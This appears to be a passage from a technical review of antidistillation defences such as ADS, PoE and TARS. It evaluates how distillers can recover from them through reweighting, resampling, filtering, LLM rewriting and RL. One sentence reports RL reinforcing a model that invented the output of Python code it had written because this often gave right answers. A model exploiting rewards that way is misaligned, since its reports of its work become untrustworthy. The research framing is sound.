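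| Token | Teacher | Proxy | Gap | PoE, weight 0.5 | PoE, weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

At a weight of 0.5, A gets $\sqrt{0.90\times0.30}$, or about 0.52, and B gets $\sqrt{0.10\times0.70}$, or about 0.26. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.66 and 0.34. Allouah and colleagues used weights of 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH in their main comparisons, so the proxy's predictions had more influence than the teacher's.

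Multiplying probabilities keeps out tokens that either model rates as extremely unlikely. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the proxy gives it 0.2, an ordinary average would give it 0.1, but the geometric mixture at equal weights gives it about 0.0004 before normalisation. A large penalty in ADS can push such a token into the text, so PoE should produce less gibberish. Chan and colleagues show that a geometric mixture has the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from the models it combines, so PoE's text departs least from the teacher and the proxy together.

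The same property limits the protection. At a weight of 1, the provider is serving the proxy's text. A student about as capable as the proxy would learn little from it, but a weaker student could still learn whatever the proxy knows. PoE also needs a proxy with the same vocabulary as the teacher, because the software matches their probabilities token by token. Allouah and colleagues used a Qwen proxy for a teacher built on Qwen.

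### Whole texts and single tokens

The theorem is about whole texts, but a language model has to pick each token before the rest of the text exists. PoE multiplies the probabilities at each token and rescales them to add up to 1 before moving on, which gives a different result from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts.

Suppose the teacher and the proxy both begin a text with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, they agree completely on the rest. After B, the teacher writes C with a probability of 0.9 and D with a probability of 0.1, and the proxy reverses these probabilities. At a weight of 0.5, the formula for whole texts gives the text beginning with A a probability of 0.625, and BC and BD 0.1875 each. The token-by-token version gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, because its calculation at the first token doesn't include the disagreement that follows B. It therefore releases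 BC, which has the largest gap and so the highest learning value, more often than the theorem recommends.

The difference can be large in practice. Chan and colleagues gave the small model GPT-2 two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied its predictions to find people who fit both. Multiplying token by token favoured bland phrases such as "a great guy", because each word was plausible when it was chosen. Multiplying the probabilities of finished texts favoured "Carl Sagan". They then compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after an opening that asked directly for a physicist and author. Across 200 completions, the correlation with those probabilities was 0.958 for the finished-text scores and 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

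That experiment used one deliberately chosen pair of prompts. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combines one model's predictions after several reasoning traces. In that work, a compute-intensive correction for whole texts mostly changed the wording of the answers, not how well the model did the task. Those predictions came from the same model answering the same question, so they probably disagreed less than a teacher and a much smaller proxy would. Neither experiment involved distillation, and the effect on PoE could be positive or negative.

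### A teacher that looks one move ahead

The teacher's tilt minimises the average learning value of the texts as released. That average applies only to a passive student, because an adaptive one will change the mixture of texts. The formulas behind ADS and PoE are therefore best responses to a passive student, even though Allouah and colleagues argue that researchers should judge defences by how well they work against adaptive students.

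Their appendix considers a teacher that moves first and expects the student to respond. It proves that an optimal pair of moves exists when the number of possible texts is finite. If the student will respond with strength $\eta^{\star}$, the teacher should minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta^{\star}v(x,y)}\Big]$$

With a single prompt, this means tilting against $e^{\eta^{\star}v}$ instead of $v$. If $\eta^{\star}$ is 1, the values 2, 0 and −1 in the earlier example become about 7.4, 1 and 0.4, so trace A stands out much more. For the same budget of 0.38, the teacher releases the traces with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59. The plain tilt gave 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71, so the teacher now uses more of the budget to make the best trace rare and less to make the worst one common.

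This does slightly worse than the plain tilt against a passive student, with a mean value of −0.58 instead of −0.64. It does better against a student with a budget of 0.24, who can raise the mean only to −0.16, compared with −0.07 under the plain tilt. A provider facing selective distillers should therefore concentrate its defence on its most instructive traces, which may be the ones that customers value most.

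The proof gives no practical way to find this defence for a language model. The right $\eta^{\star}$ depends on the student's budget, which the provider does not know, and on the released distribution itself. The sum also runs over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different traces of 1,000 tokens. With $v_{\mathrm{grad}}$ or $v_{\mathrm{gap}}$, the plain tilt splits into a separate factor for each token, which makes it much easier to approximate.

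### One strength for every prompt

The game limits the teacher's average divergence over all prompts, so the theorem gives a single strength $\lambda$ for all of them. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), which adapts ADS to image classifiers, shows how this can fail. A classifier's confidence varies widely between pictures. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two classes was below 0.7 for a tenth of the pictures and above 15 for another tenth. A change too small to affect the confident predictions can therefore reverse the uncertain ones. At a strength of 0.5, the student lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy and the teacher lost 12.2.

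The remedy calculates, for each image, the largest strength that leaves the teacher's top class unchanged. The teacher's accuracy therefore stays the same, while the student's falls by 17.4 points. Using a single strength for all images, the same harm to the student would lower the teacher's accuracy by 27.5 points.

The distiller can respond by ignoring the altered probabilities and training on the top class alone. In two tests, students trained this way scored 17.1 and 29.7 points higher than those trained on the defended probabilities. The defence therefore removes only the advantage of soft labels. It also does not carry over directly to reasoning traces, because whether a long solution is correct depends on many tokens together. But it does suggest that a provider should limit the damage to each reply, not just the average damage, because good answers to other customers do not help a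 customer who receives a spoiled one.

### A game with limits on detectability

The researchers behind *Hiding in Plain Sight* start from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in someone else's training data. In antidistillation the provider does the planting, and the distiller has no clean copies of the traces to fall back on. They write the provider's problem as

$$\tilde{D}^{\star}=\arg\max_{\tilde{D}\in\mathcal{B}}\;\inf_{A\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(A(\tilde{D});x)\big]$$

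The provider chooses a set of altered traces $\tilde{D}$ from an allowed collection $\mathcal{B}$. The distiller then trains a model on these traces, using a training procedure $A$ chosen from a collection $\mathcal{F}$. The provider wants this model to have a high loss.

The provider can use $\mathcal{B}$ to limit detectability. It might allow only traces whose distribution stays within a given KL divergence of the original, or only those that pass a test such as a limit on perplexity. Allouah and colleagues also use a KL limit, but to protect customers. Avoiding detection and protecting customers can conflict. A distiller may not notice that a few sentences have been neatly removed from a trace, even if their removal makes it useless to a customer. An odd phrase may be easy to spot but leave the trace usable.

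The distiller has far more freedom in this version, because a procedure in $\mathcal{F}$ can filter the traces, rewrite them, or train a different kind of model. The loss is measured on the model that the procedure produces, so the formula accounts for how examples work together. In Allouah and colleagues' game, the value of a dataset is the average value of its texts, and a student with an unlimited budget would train on its best trace alone. Real students need variety, which the learning values leave out and $\rho$ partly makes up for.

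If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every conceivable procedure, no defence could work, because one of those procedures would ignore the traces and output a perfect model. $\mathcal{F}$ should therefore contain only procedures that a distiller could actually carry out. It should at least include discarding the traces and keeping the original student, so that a distiller never has to accept a result worse than the undistilled baseline.

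The paper shows that ADS and DOGe both fit the formula if $\mathcal{F}$ contains only ordinary training on the traces as received. ADS chooses each token greedily instead of planning the whole dataset, and DOGe chooses among versions of the teacher that stay accurate enough. But the paper does not solve the general problem. Its own method, TARS, adopts the formula's aim of making few and inconspicuous changes, but the formula does not prove that deleting those sentences is the best move. Allouah and colleagues consider a narrower student, which lets them derive explicit formulas.

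### Does learning value predict what a student learns?

The tilts in Allouah and colleagues' game depend on $v$, and if $v$ is wrong, they are optimal for the wrong goal. The choice of proxy alone can greatly affect the teacher's accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy and the chosen strength, ADS left the teacher at about 82% accuracy on GSM8K. With a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy and the same strength, the teacher fell to 21%, although choosing a new strength brought it back to 82%. PoE was less sensitive to the proxy, and its teacher fell from about 82% to 78%.

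Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, provide some evidence on whether likelihood is a good guide. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five students on each teacher's traces, and tested them on four sets of competition problems. For each set of traces, they also measured the average surprisal, which is the untrained student's negative log-likelihood per token. For the Qwen2.5-7B student, six of the teachers compared as follows:

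| Teacher | Average surprisal | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

Traces with moderate surprisal taught this student best, and the most surprising ones taught it worst. But PoE's learning value keeps rising as a text becomes less likely under the proxy, so PoE may use part of its budget to suppress text that is too strange for the student to learn from. The comparison is inexact because $v_{\mathrm{gap}}$ also depends on how likely the text is under the teacher.

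Gradient-based scores did not do much better than surprisal. Across the five students, the correlation between a set's score and the student's later accuracy averaged 0.49 for surprisal and 0.55 to 0.59 for two gradient-based scores. An influence score, which is conceptually closer to $v_{\mathrm{grad}}$, had correlations between 0.19 and 0.59 in absolute value for individual students but averaged only 0.11, so a high score must have gone with better results for some students and worse results for others. These tests compared different teachers' normal traces, whereas the game requires ranking a single teacher's possible replies, so a score that fails at the first task might still work for the second.

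Yang and colleagues found a much better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.86. It is the average rank of a trace's tokens in the student's predictions divided by their average surprisal, and lower is better. A token that the student ranked second and gave a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, so it scores 2 divided by 2.3, or about 0.9. One with a rank of 30 and a probability of 0.01 scores about 6.5. Good traces contain tokens that the student was unlikely to write but ranked near the top. A provider could use this ratio to define $v$, but it does not split into a sum over tokens, so it would not give a simple rule for sampling one token at a time.

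## How much does a student recover by selecting and cleaning its training data?

A distiller rarely has to train on every reply as it arrived. It can favour the better traces, have another model rewrite them, or ask the teacher the same question again. Researchers have tried each of these methods against at least one defence, always with small students and mostly on mathematics.

### Weighting each trace by how much it helps

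In the distillation game, an adaptive student's best move is to give more weight to texts with a higher learning value. Allouah and colleagues turned this into a training procedure that repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of defended traces, and compute the gradient of the student's loss on a set of held-out problems.
2. For each trace, compute the gradient of its log-probability and compare the two directions. The trace scores highly if making it more probable would also lower the loss on the held-out problems.
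3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Update the student on the batch, multiplying each trace's loss by its weight.

The score is the gradient-based learning value from the game. A trace $i$ with the score $v_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets how selective the student is, and the scores change as the student learns. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, three traces with scores of 3, 1 and −2 get weights of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. A passive student would give each trace a weight of 0.33.

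The theorem behind this rule compares replies to the same prompt. In the experiments, each problem had only one trace and each batch held six traces, so the procedure compared traces for different problems. It may therefore have favoured useful problems as well as undamaged traces.

The procedure sends no new queries to the teacher, but it takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. The distiller must score each trace separately and recompute the gradient on the held-out problems at every step. The distiller also needs good solutions to those problems. The experiments set aside 2,246 problems for GSM8K and 2,500 for MATH, compared with 5,238 and 5,000 for training. Both datasets include solutions written by people, but a distiller copying a newer skill may have no reliable solutions other than the teacher's.

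### What reweighting recovered

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student as the original ADS experiments. Their passive and adaptive students trained on the same traces with the same settings, apart from the weights. The results are averages over three random seeds, with accuracies in % and generation time relative to the undefended teacher:

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
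|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.00 |
| | ADS | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.93 |
| | PoE | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00 |
| | ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85 |
| | PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the passive student's score by 23 points and PoE lowered it by 18. For the adaptive student, the reductions were only 5 points with ADS and 7 with PoE. The teacher lost roughly as much accuracy, about 5 points with ADS and 6 with PoE.

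Even the passive students learned a lot from the defended traces. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, the same Llama student scored only 0.76% on GSM8K before any training, so neither defence came close to making the data worthless. Dao and colleagues measured the untrained student at 43.5% in a different set-up, so much of the gain may come from learning to write out a full solution rather than from getting better at arithmetic.

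The adaptive student had the advantage of held-out solutions, which the passive student lacked. The experiment did not train a student directly on those solutions, so it did not measure how much they would help on their own. But reweighting brought no gain when the teacher was undefended, so the solutions probably helped mainly by exposing damaged traces.

How much there is to recover also depends on the set-up. When Dao and colleagues tested ADS with the same three models and a similar loss of teacher accuracy, their passive students, which didn't use reweighting, did about as well as the adaptive student here. So the passive student's 34% and the 17-point recovery aren't stable properties of ADS.

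GSM8K may also make recovery easy. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on reasoning output from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student scored 52% to 55%, no better than when trained on output from the undefended 7-billion-parameter teacher. It seems to reach its limit on school arithmetic once it has learned to write out its working, and fairly few good traces may be enough to teach it that. A skill that needs more varied examples could be harder to recover from the undamaged part of a dataset.

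The MATH results show the same pattern but are much noisier, because the student's scores span only about six points. PoE's passive average of 9.0% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the apparent recovery of 3.9 points could be due to chance. The recovery of 4.5 points against ADS is more convincing.

Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound, because a distiller with other methods available can still use reweighting. That is a fair description, although they did not test any combination of methods.

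### Choosing between ADS and PoE

Against a passive student on GSM8K, ADS looks clearly stronger than PoE. An adaptive student scored 2 points lower under PoE than under ADS, but that gap is within the variation between runs. The choice between them then depends on generation time and text quality. PoE produces better text and added 64% to the teacher's generation time on GSM8K, compared with 193% for ADS.

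Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the quality of the traces from 1 to 5, based on whether a reader could identify and check each step, regardless of length or style. PoE had more high-scoring traces than ADS on both datasets and came much closer to the undefended teacher. A person also rated 30 of the traces without knowing which teacher had written each one. Claude's ratings differed from the person's by 0.4 points on average and were only slightly higher overall.

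PoE's traces are also shorter and more direct. One problem gives the rule $f(xy)=f(x)/y$ and the value $f(30)=20$, and asks for $f(40)$. The undefended teacher's trace starts with the guess that $f(x)=k/x$, calculates $k=600$, gets 15, and then turns to another method to confirm it. The PoE trace puts $x=30$ and $y=4/3$ into the rule and gets 15. The shorter trace suits a reader who wants to check the answer. PoE also removes much of the doubting and rechecking that PART and TARS remove on purpose, so its effect may come partly from this change of style, as well as from the gap in learning value that it targets.

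### Why simple filtering recovered less

Reweighting may work by avoiding damaged traces, but filtering out such traces with two mechanical rules recovered less accuracy. Allouah and colleagues removed any trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated one token more than eight times in a row. For this test, they generated new traces with slightly stronger defences. Filtering raised the passive student's accuracy by 2.58 points to about 35% against ADS, and by 5.46 points to about 37% against PoE. The adaptive student reached 51.0% against ADS and 49.2% against PoE without filtering.

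However, both filters were crude. Neither would catch one printed ADS trace, about empty seats on an aeroplane, that repeats "raid" seven times, restates the question twice and never solves it. Checking final answers against known ones probably would catch it, and any distiller with the solutions needed for reweighting could do that. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting beats two weak filters, but not that it beats careful filtering.

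The best filter also depends on the defence. Dao and colleagues discarded the most surprising traces, which helped the student far more against CALA than against ADS.

The new traces also gave a different ranking of the defences. PoE's unfiltered passive student scored about 31%, down from 39% in the main experiment and slightly below the 33% under ADS. PoE's teacher was about 2 points more accurate than before, whereas a stronger defence should, if anything, have made it less accurate. The ranking of ADS and PoE against a passive student therefore seems unsettled.

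Reweighting needs some good traces to favour. This became clear when Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half its size:

| Defence | Teacher accuracy (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS, original strength | 21.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ADS, new strength | 81.6 | 39.8 | 51.7 |
| PoE, original strength | 78.0 | 45.2 | 52.9 |

The adaptive student gained 8 to 12 points at both settings where the teacher remained usable. When the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%, too low for any provider to sell the model, reweighting gave no gain. One reason may be that the weights in each batch always add up to 1, so if all six traces are bad, the student still trains on them with the same total weight. With only a fifth of answers correct, about a quarter of batches would contain no correct answer. A distiller could fix this by discarding bad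 traces before forming the batches.

### Asking again and choosing the best reply

A distiller can ask each question several times to get more good traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes two such attacks on ADS and on TARS, which deletes doubts, plans and checks from a finished trace (up to ten sentences per trace in these tests). The attacker asked the 7-billion-parameter teacher each of 2,470 MATH problems four times, kept one reply per problem and trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student on those replies.

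In one attack, the attacker kept the longest reply with a correct answer, on the theory that a longer trace had lost less to TARS. The other attack also cleaned the text. Against TARS, the attacker again preferred the longest correct reply but passed over any that broke off early or consisted mostly of repetition. Against ADS, which tends to fill traces with repeated tokens, the attacker preferred the shortest correct reply and then deleted the remaining repetition, about 239 tokens per trace. The results were:

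| Defence | Training traces | Correct answers in the traces (%) | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS | One reply, no selection | 55.6 | 11.85 |
| | Longest correct reply | 68.6 | 11.94 |
| | Longest correct reply, cleaned | 68.6 | 9.03 |
| ADS | One reply, no selection | 36.6 | 7.94 |
| | Longest correct reply | 71.8 | 10.97 |
| | Shortest correct reply, cleaned | 71.8 | 10.52 |

Selection raised the ADS student's score by about 3 points. It barely changed the TARS student's score, which rose by 0.09 points, or about two problems out of 2,480, and selection with cleaning lowered it. The researchers conclude that TARS is robust to these attacks and ADS is fragile. But ADS still protected the teacher slightly better, since the attacker's best result was 10.97% against ADS and 11.94% against TARS. The researchers attribute this difference to the strengths they chose. ADS also reduced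 the teacher's accuracy much more than TARS did.

Each student's score comes from a single training run, so neither the one-point difference between the defences nor the surprising harm from cleaning the TARS traces means much. The test also lacks a student trained on the best of four undefended replies. A distiller could select replies from an undefended teacher too, so without that comparison the results can't show how much of the available benefit either defence removed.

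The results for ADS and TARS probably differ because of how each defence spreads its damage across replies. ADS disturbs a random process, so one reply may collapse into repetition while another to the same question stays mostly sound. Almost 60% of the ADS traces in this test had degenerated badly. If each reply had an independent 36.6% chance of being correct, four attempts would produce at least one correct reply 84% of the time. The attacker found one for about 72% of the problems, presumably because some problems were too hard on every attempt.

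TARS deletes sentences from every trace in the same order of priority, so all four replies to a question have lost the same kinds of sentence. Choosing the longest reply may keep a few of them, but selection can't restore what is missing from all four. Reweighting would have the same problem, and Allouah and colleagues tested it only against ADS and PoE. A distiller facing a defence like TARS therefore has to repair the traces.

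### Paraphrasing with a weak tool

Ma and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing could repair the traces that their method had rewritten in obscure language. They ran the traces through Parrot, a sentence-level paraphraser, and trained students on the output. These students did even worse than those trained on the rewritten traces without paraphrasing. They suggest that paraphrasing further damages the structure of the reasoning.

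KPOD, a distillation method that gives more weight to the most informative steps within each trace, also made the students worse.

Both attacks probably failed mainly because the traces contained too little reasoning to work with, rather than because the defence was strong. Allouah and colleagues found that 71.7% of the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had released contained five words or fewer. A paraphraser cannot restore reasoning that is no longer in the text, and KPOD has no steps to emphasise in a trace that short. The failures are therefore some evidence about withholding reasoning, but almost none about whether obscure prose can protect it.

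Parrot also seems poorly suited to mathematics. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant a watermark, and told the rewriter to keep the logical steps and the final answer unchanged. Those traces contained no deliberate obstacle to learning, but Parrot still lowered the accuracy of the students trained on them. Its failure on defended traces therefore doesn't show that the defence resisted it.

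### Rewriting with a capable language model

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested a weak and a strong rewriting tool against their defence, which steers the teacher into one of four distracting styles. The weaker tool was DIPPER, a paraphraser built on the older language model T5. It is more powerful than Parrot because it handles whole paragraphs and can reorder sentences. On GSM8K, students trained on the paraphrased traces did no better than students trained on the unparaphrased ones. DIPPER had changed the wording but left the digressions and false starts in place.

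The stronger tool was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight language model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed that the distiller did not know which styles the provider had used, so they wrote one general instruction for all of them. They asked the model to preserve every fact, calculation and final answer, keep the steps in the same order, remove anything irrelevant, and write in a plain, consistent tone.

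Rewriting the traces was enough to make them easy to learn from on both GSM8K and MATH. In one example, a group orders a $10 appetiser and four main courses at $20 each, and leaves a 20% tip. One trace had begun with an unrelated subject and another with a wrong method. After rewriting, both were short lists of the same sums, giving $80 for the main courses, $90 with the appetiser and $108 with the tip.

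After rewriting, the three most disruptive styles produced better training data than the mildest one, "scratchpad". Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to length, since the disruptive traces gave the rewriter more material to work with, while the scratchpad traces were already short. A provider that lengthens its traces to confuse a student may therefore give a competent rewriter more to use.

The repair also takes little compute. The steered answers averaged 314 tokens in a small sample, so answers to all 7,473 GSM8K training problems would total about 2.3 million tokens. The teacher, which is nearly as large as the rewriter, wrote its steered answers to those problems in about two hours on a single graphics card. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that a capable rewriter can substantially undermine their defence. They present the method as a low-cost deterrent that makes distillation more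 expensive, but these figures suggest that the added expense is small.

Some of what the students learned may have come from the rewriter, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It is slightly larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher and could probably have solved most of these problems without seeing the teacher's answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also noticed that it sometimes altered the reasoning despite its instructions. The experiment did not include a student trained on the rewriter's own solutions, which would have shown how much the teacher contributed.

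This matters most for frontier models, because a distiller copying one presumably has no equally capable rewriter. But following a solution and restating it plainly is easier than finding it. A weaker model could probably remove a digression from a proof it could not have written, though it might also delete a difficult step by mistake. The experiment does not show how much weaker than the teacher the rewriter can be before the repair fails.

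### Why a failed attack proves little

If Ngo and Chattopadhyay had tested only DIPPER, they would have wrongly concluded that their defence was robust to rewriting. A distiller needs only one method that works, and can try several on a small sample, measure each student on held-out problems and keep the best. A failed attack therefore rules out only that attack with that tool and those settings, while a successful one sets a lower bound on how much a distiller can recover.

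A failed attack is more informative if the researchers also run it on undefended traces. If the student gets worse there too, as seems likely with Parrot, the failure is due to the tool. The attack should also suit the damage the defence does. Picking the longest reply was a reasonable response to a defence that shortens traces, but TARS leaves gaps, and the obvious repair is to have a language model fill them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* doesn't test this. The trace inversion experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could work at least in part, since their model rebuilt useful reasoning from summaries that left out far more than ten sentences.

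## Does the protection survive further training with reinforcement learning?

Nearly all the experiments so far tested the student as soon as fine-tuning ended. A company building a reasoning model would normally go on to train it with RL, which might repair the damage from a defence. Javaheri and colleagues argued in September 2026 that ignoring this step makes some defences look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues tested the CALA defence that October, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested their distracting styles in November, but neither team trained its students any further.

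### Would a distiller bother with RL?

Javaheri and colleagues trained open models from three families by distillation alone, by RL alone, and by distillation followed by RL, using the same questions for every method. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, or one with 1.5 billion for the smallest student. The scores below are average accuracies (%) over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, which also uses MATH problems.

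| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma, 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

The combination did best every time, so a distiller who wants the strongest model has good reason to use both. It beat RL alone by more than 6 points for Gemma and Llama. For the Qwen models, the advantage was 1.3 points or less, which may be noise. The paper gives two different scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model after RL alone, 64.6% and 62.0%.

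RL alone also beat distillation alone for all five students, but the distillation used only one trace for each of roughly 8,000 questions. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on between 36,000 and 2.2 million examples, and it kept improving as the data grew. A distiller with millions of traces would probably gain more from them, so a defence could remove a larger benefit.

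One larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did better with distillation than with RL. It tended to write Python programs and then make up their output. RL reinforced this behaviour because it often produced the right answer. The teacher's traces contained no code, and distillation removed the behaviour.

### Pass@k

A student's accuracy doesn't show how much RL could still add. A better guide is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate, given by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, is

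$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the problems. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per problem. A student that solves a problem in 5 of its 256 attempts has a pass@1 of about 2% on that problem but a pass@128 of about 97%.

Occasional successes matter because RL has nothing else to reinforce. In Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, the RL algorithm in these experiments, the model makes 8 or 16 attempts at each question, and attempt $i$ gets the weight

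$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}$$

where $S_i$ is its score. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight are correct. The correct attempts get a weight of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the questions on which the model most needs to learn something new, and that it needs some outside help before RL can begin to work on them.

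Distillation can provide that help. A student that always solves the same half of the problems in a set and never solves the rest is more accurate than one that solves every problem 30% of the time, but RL cannot improve the first student. The second has about a 94% chance of solving any given problem at least once in eight attempts, so RL can work on nearly every problem.

In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more at large $k$. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence that each method reduces. Distillation penalises a student heavily for assigning low probability to anything the teacher writes. If the teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half, the student has to learn some of both, even if it makes mistakes. RL gives full reward to a student that always uses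 algebra.

To make this precise, they define an ideal teacher $p^{\star}$ that gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a student with distribution $p_S$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p^{\star}) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r] - H(p_S) + \log Z$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how varied the student's answers are, and $Z$ is a constant. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta H$, which is RL with a bonus for variety. The student now comes first in the divergence, which therefore penalises writing wrong answers much more than leaving out a correct method. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative.

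*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that distillation widened the range of solvable problems in their tests only when it brought new knowledge. Teaching reasoning patterns alone improved results on easier questions and worsened them on the hardest.

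Pass@k is also flawed because it counts correct answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required the reasoning to be correct too, and found that RL improved results at every $k$. So a model's pass@k before RL is not a strict limit on what RL can achieve.

A student's pass@k after fine-tuning is still a useful predictor of how well it will perform after RL. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and compared their ranking after fine-tuning with their ranking after RL. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.78 when they ranked the fine-tuned models by accuracy, and between 0.92 and 0.98 when they used pass@64. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* argues that researchers should also judge defences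 by pass@k. A defence that lowers a student's accuracy but leaves its pass@k intact may only delay the benefit of distillation until the student is trained with RL.

### Antidistillation sampling before and after RL

To test this on a real defence, Javaheri and colleagues applied ADS to a Qwen teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and distilled it into Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The students' average scores over the same three tests were as follows (accuracy in %):

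| Training data | After fine-tuning | Gap to undefended | After RL | Gap to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | – | 40.3 | – |
| Undefended traces | 38.0 | – | 40.6 | – |
| ADS, low | 34.9 | −3.1 | 40.8 | +0.2 |
| ADS, mild | 30.7 | −7.3 | 41.3 | +0.7 |
| ADS, high | 13.1 | −24.9 | 34.3 | −6.3 |

RL closed the gap completely at the two lower strengths. But there was almost nothing to protect in this set-up, because a student that had never seen the teacher's traces scored 40.3% after RL, only 0.3 points below one distilled from undefended traces. RL may take any reasonable starting point to about 40%. The results on Minerva Math alone are better evidence, because undefended traces raised the final score there from 36.9% to 39.4%. Students trained on the low and mild ADS traces reached 39.3% and 39.2%, so they kept nearly all of this small benefit.

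The high setting did lasting damage, probably because it left RL too little to reinforce. After fine-tuning, that student solved only 7.6% of MATH-500, compared with 19.2% before any training. Javaheri and colleagues attribute the damage to a very bad teacher, and one of their examples supports this. The question gives the cost of two burgers and a soda, and of one burger and two sodas, and asks for the price of a soda. The heavily altered trace gives a price for each item before any calculation, arrives at 45 cents instead of 90, and then continues with instructions for a mathematics teacher. No provider could sell a model that produces traces like this, and a distiller could discard them and run RL on the original student.

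### A repeat with a different result

The appendix describes a second ADS test, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a Llama-3.2-3B student and harder questions. This time the damage outlasted RL (average accuracy in %):

| Training data | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended traces | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, low | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, mild | 14.0 | 21.4 |

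After RL, the defended students were further behind the undefended student. The gap grew from 1.4 to 5.6 points at the low strength and from 4.5 to 6.5 at the mild strength. Both defended students also finished below the student trained only with RL. That comparison may not be fair, because the RL-only student's final score is identical to a score from an earlier run on easier questions.

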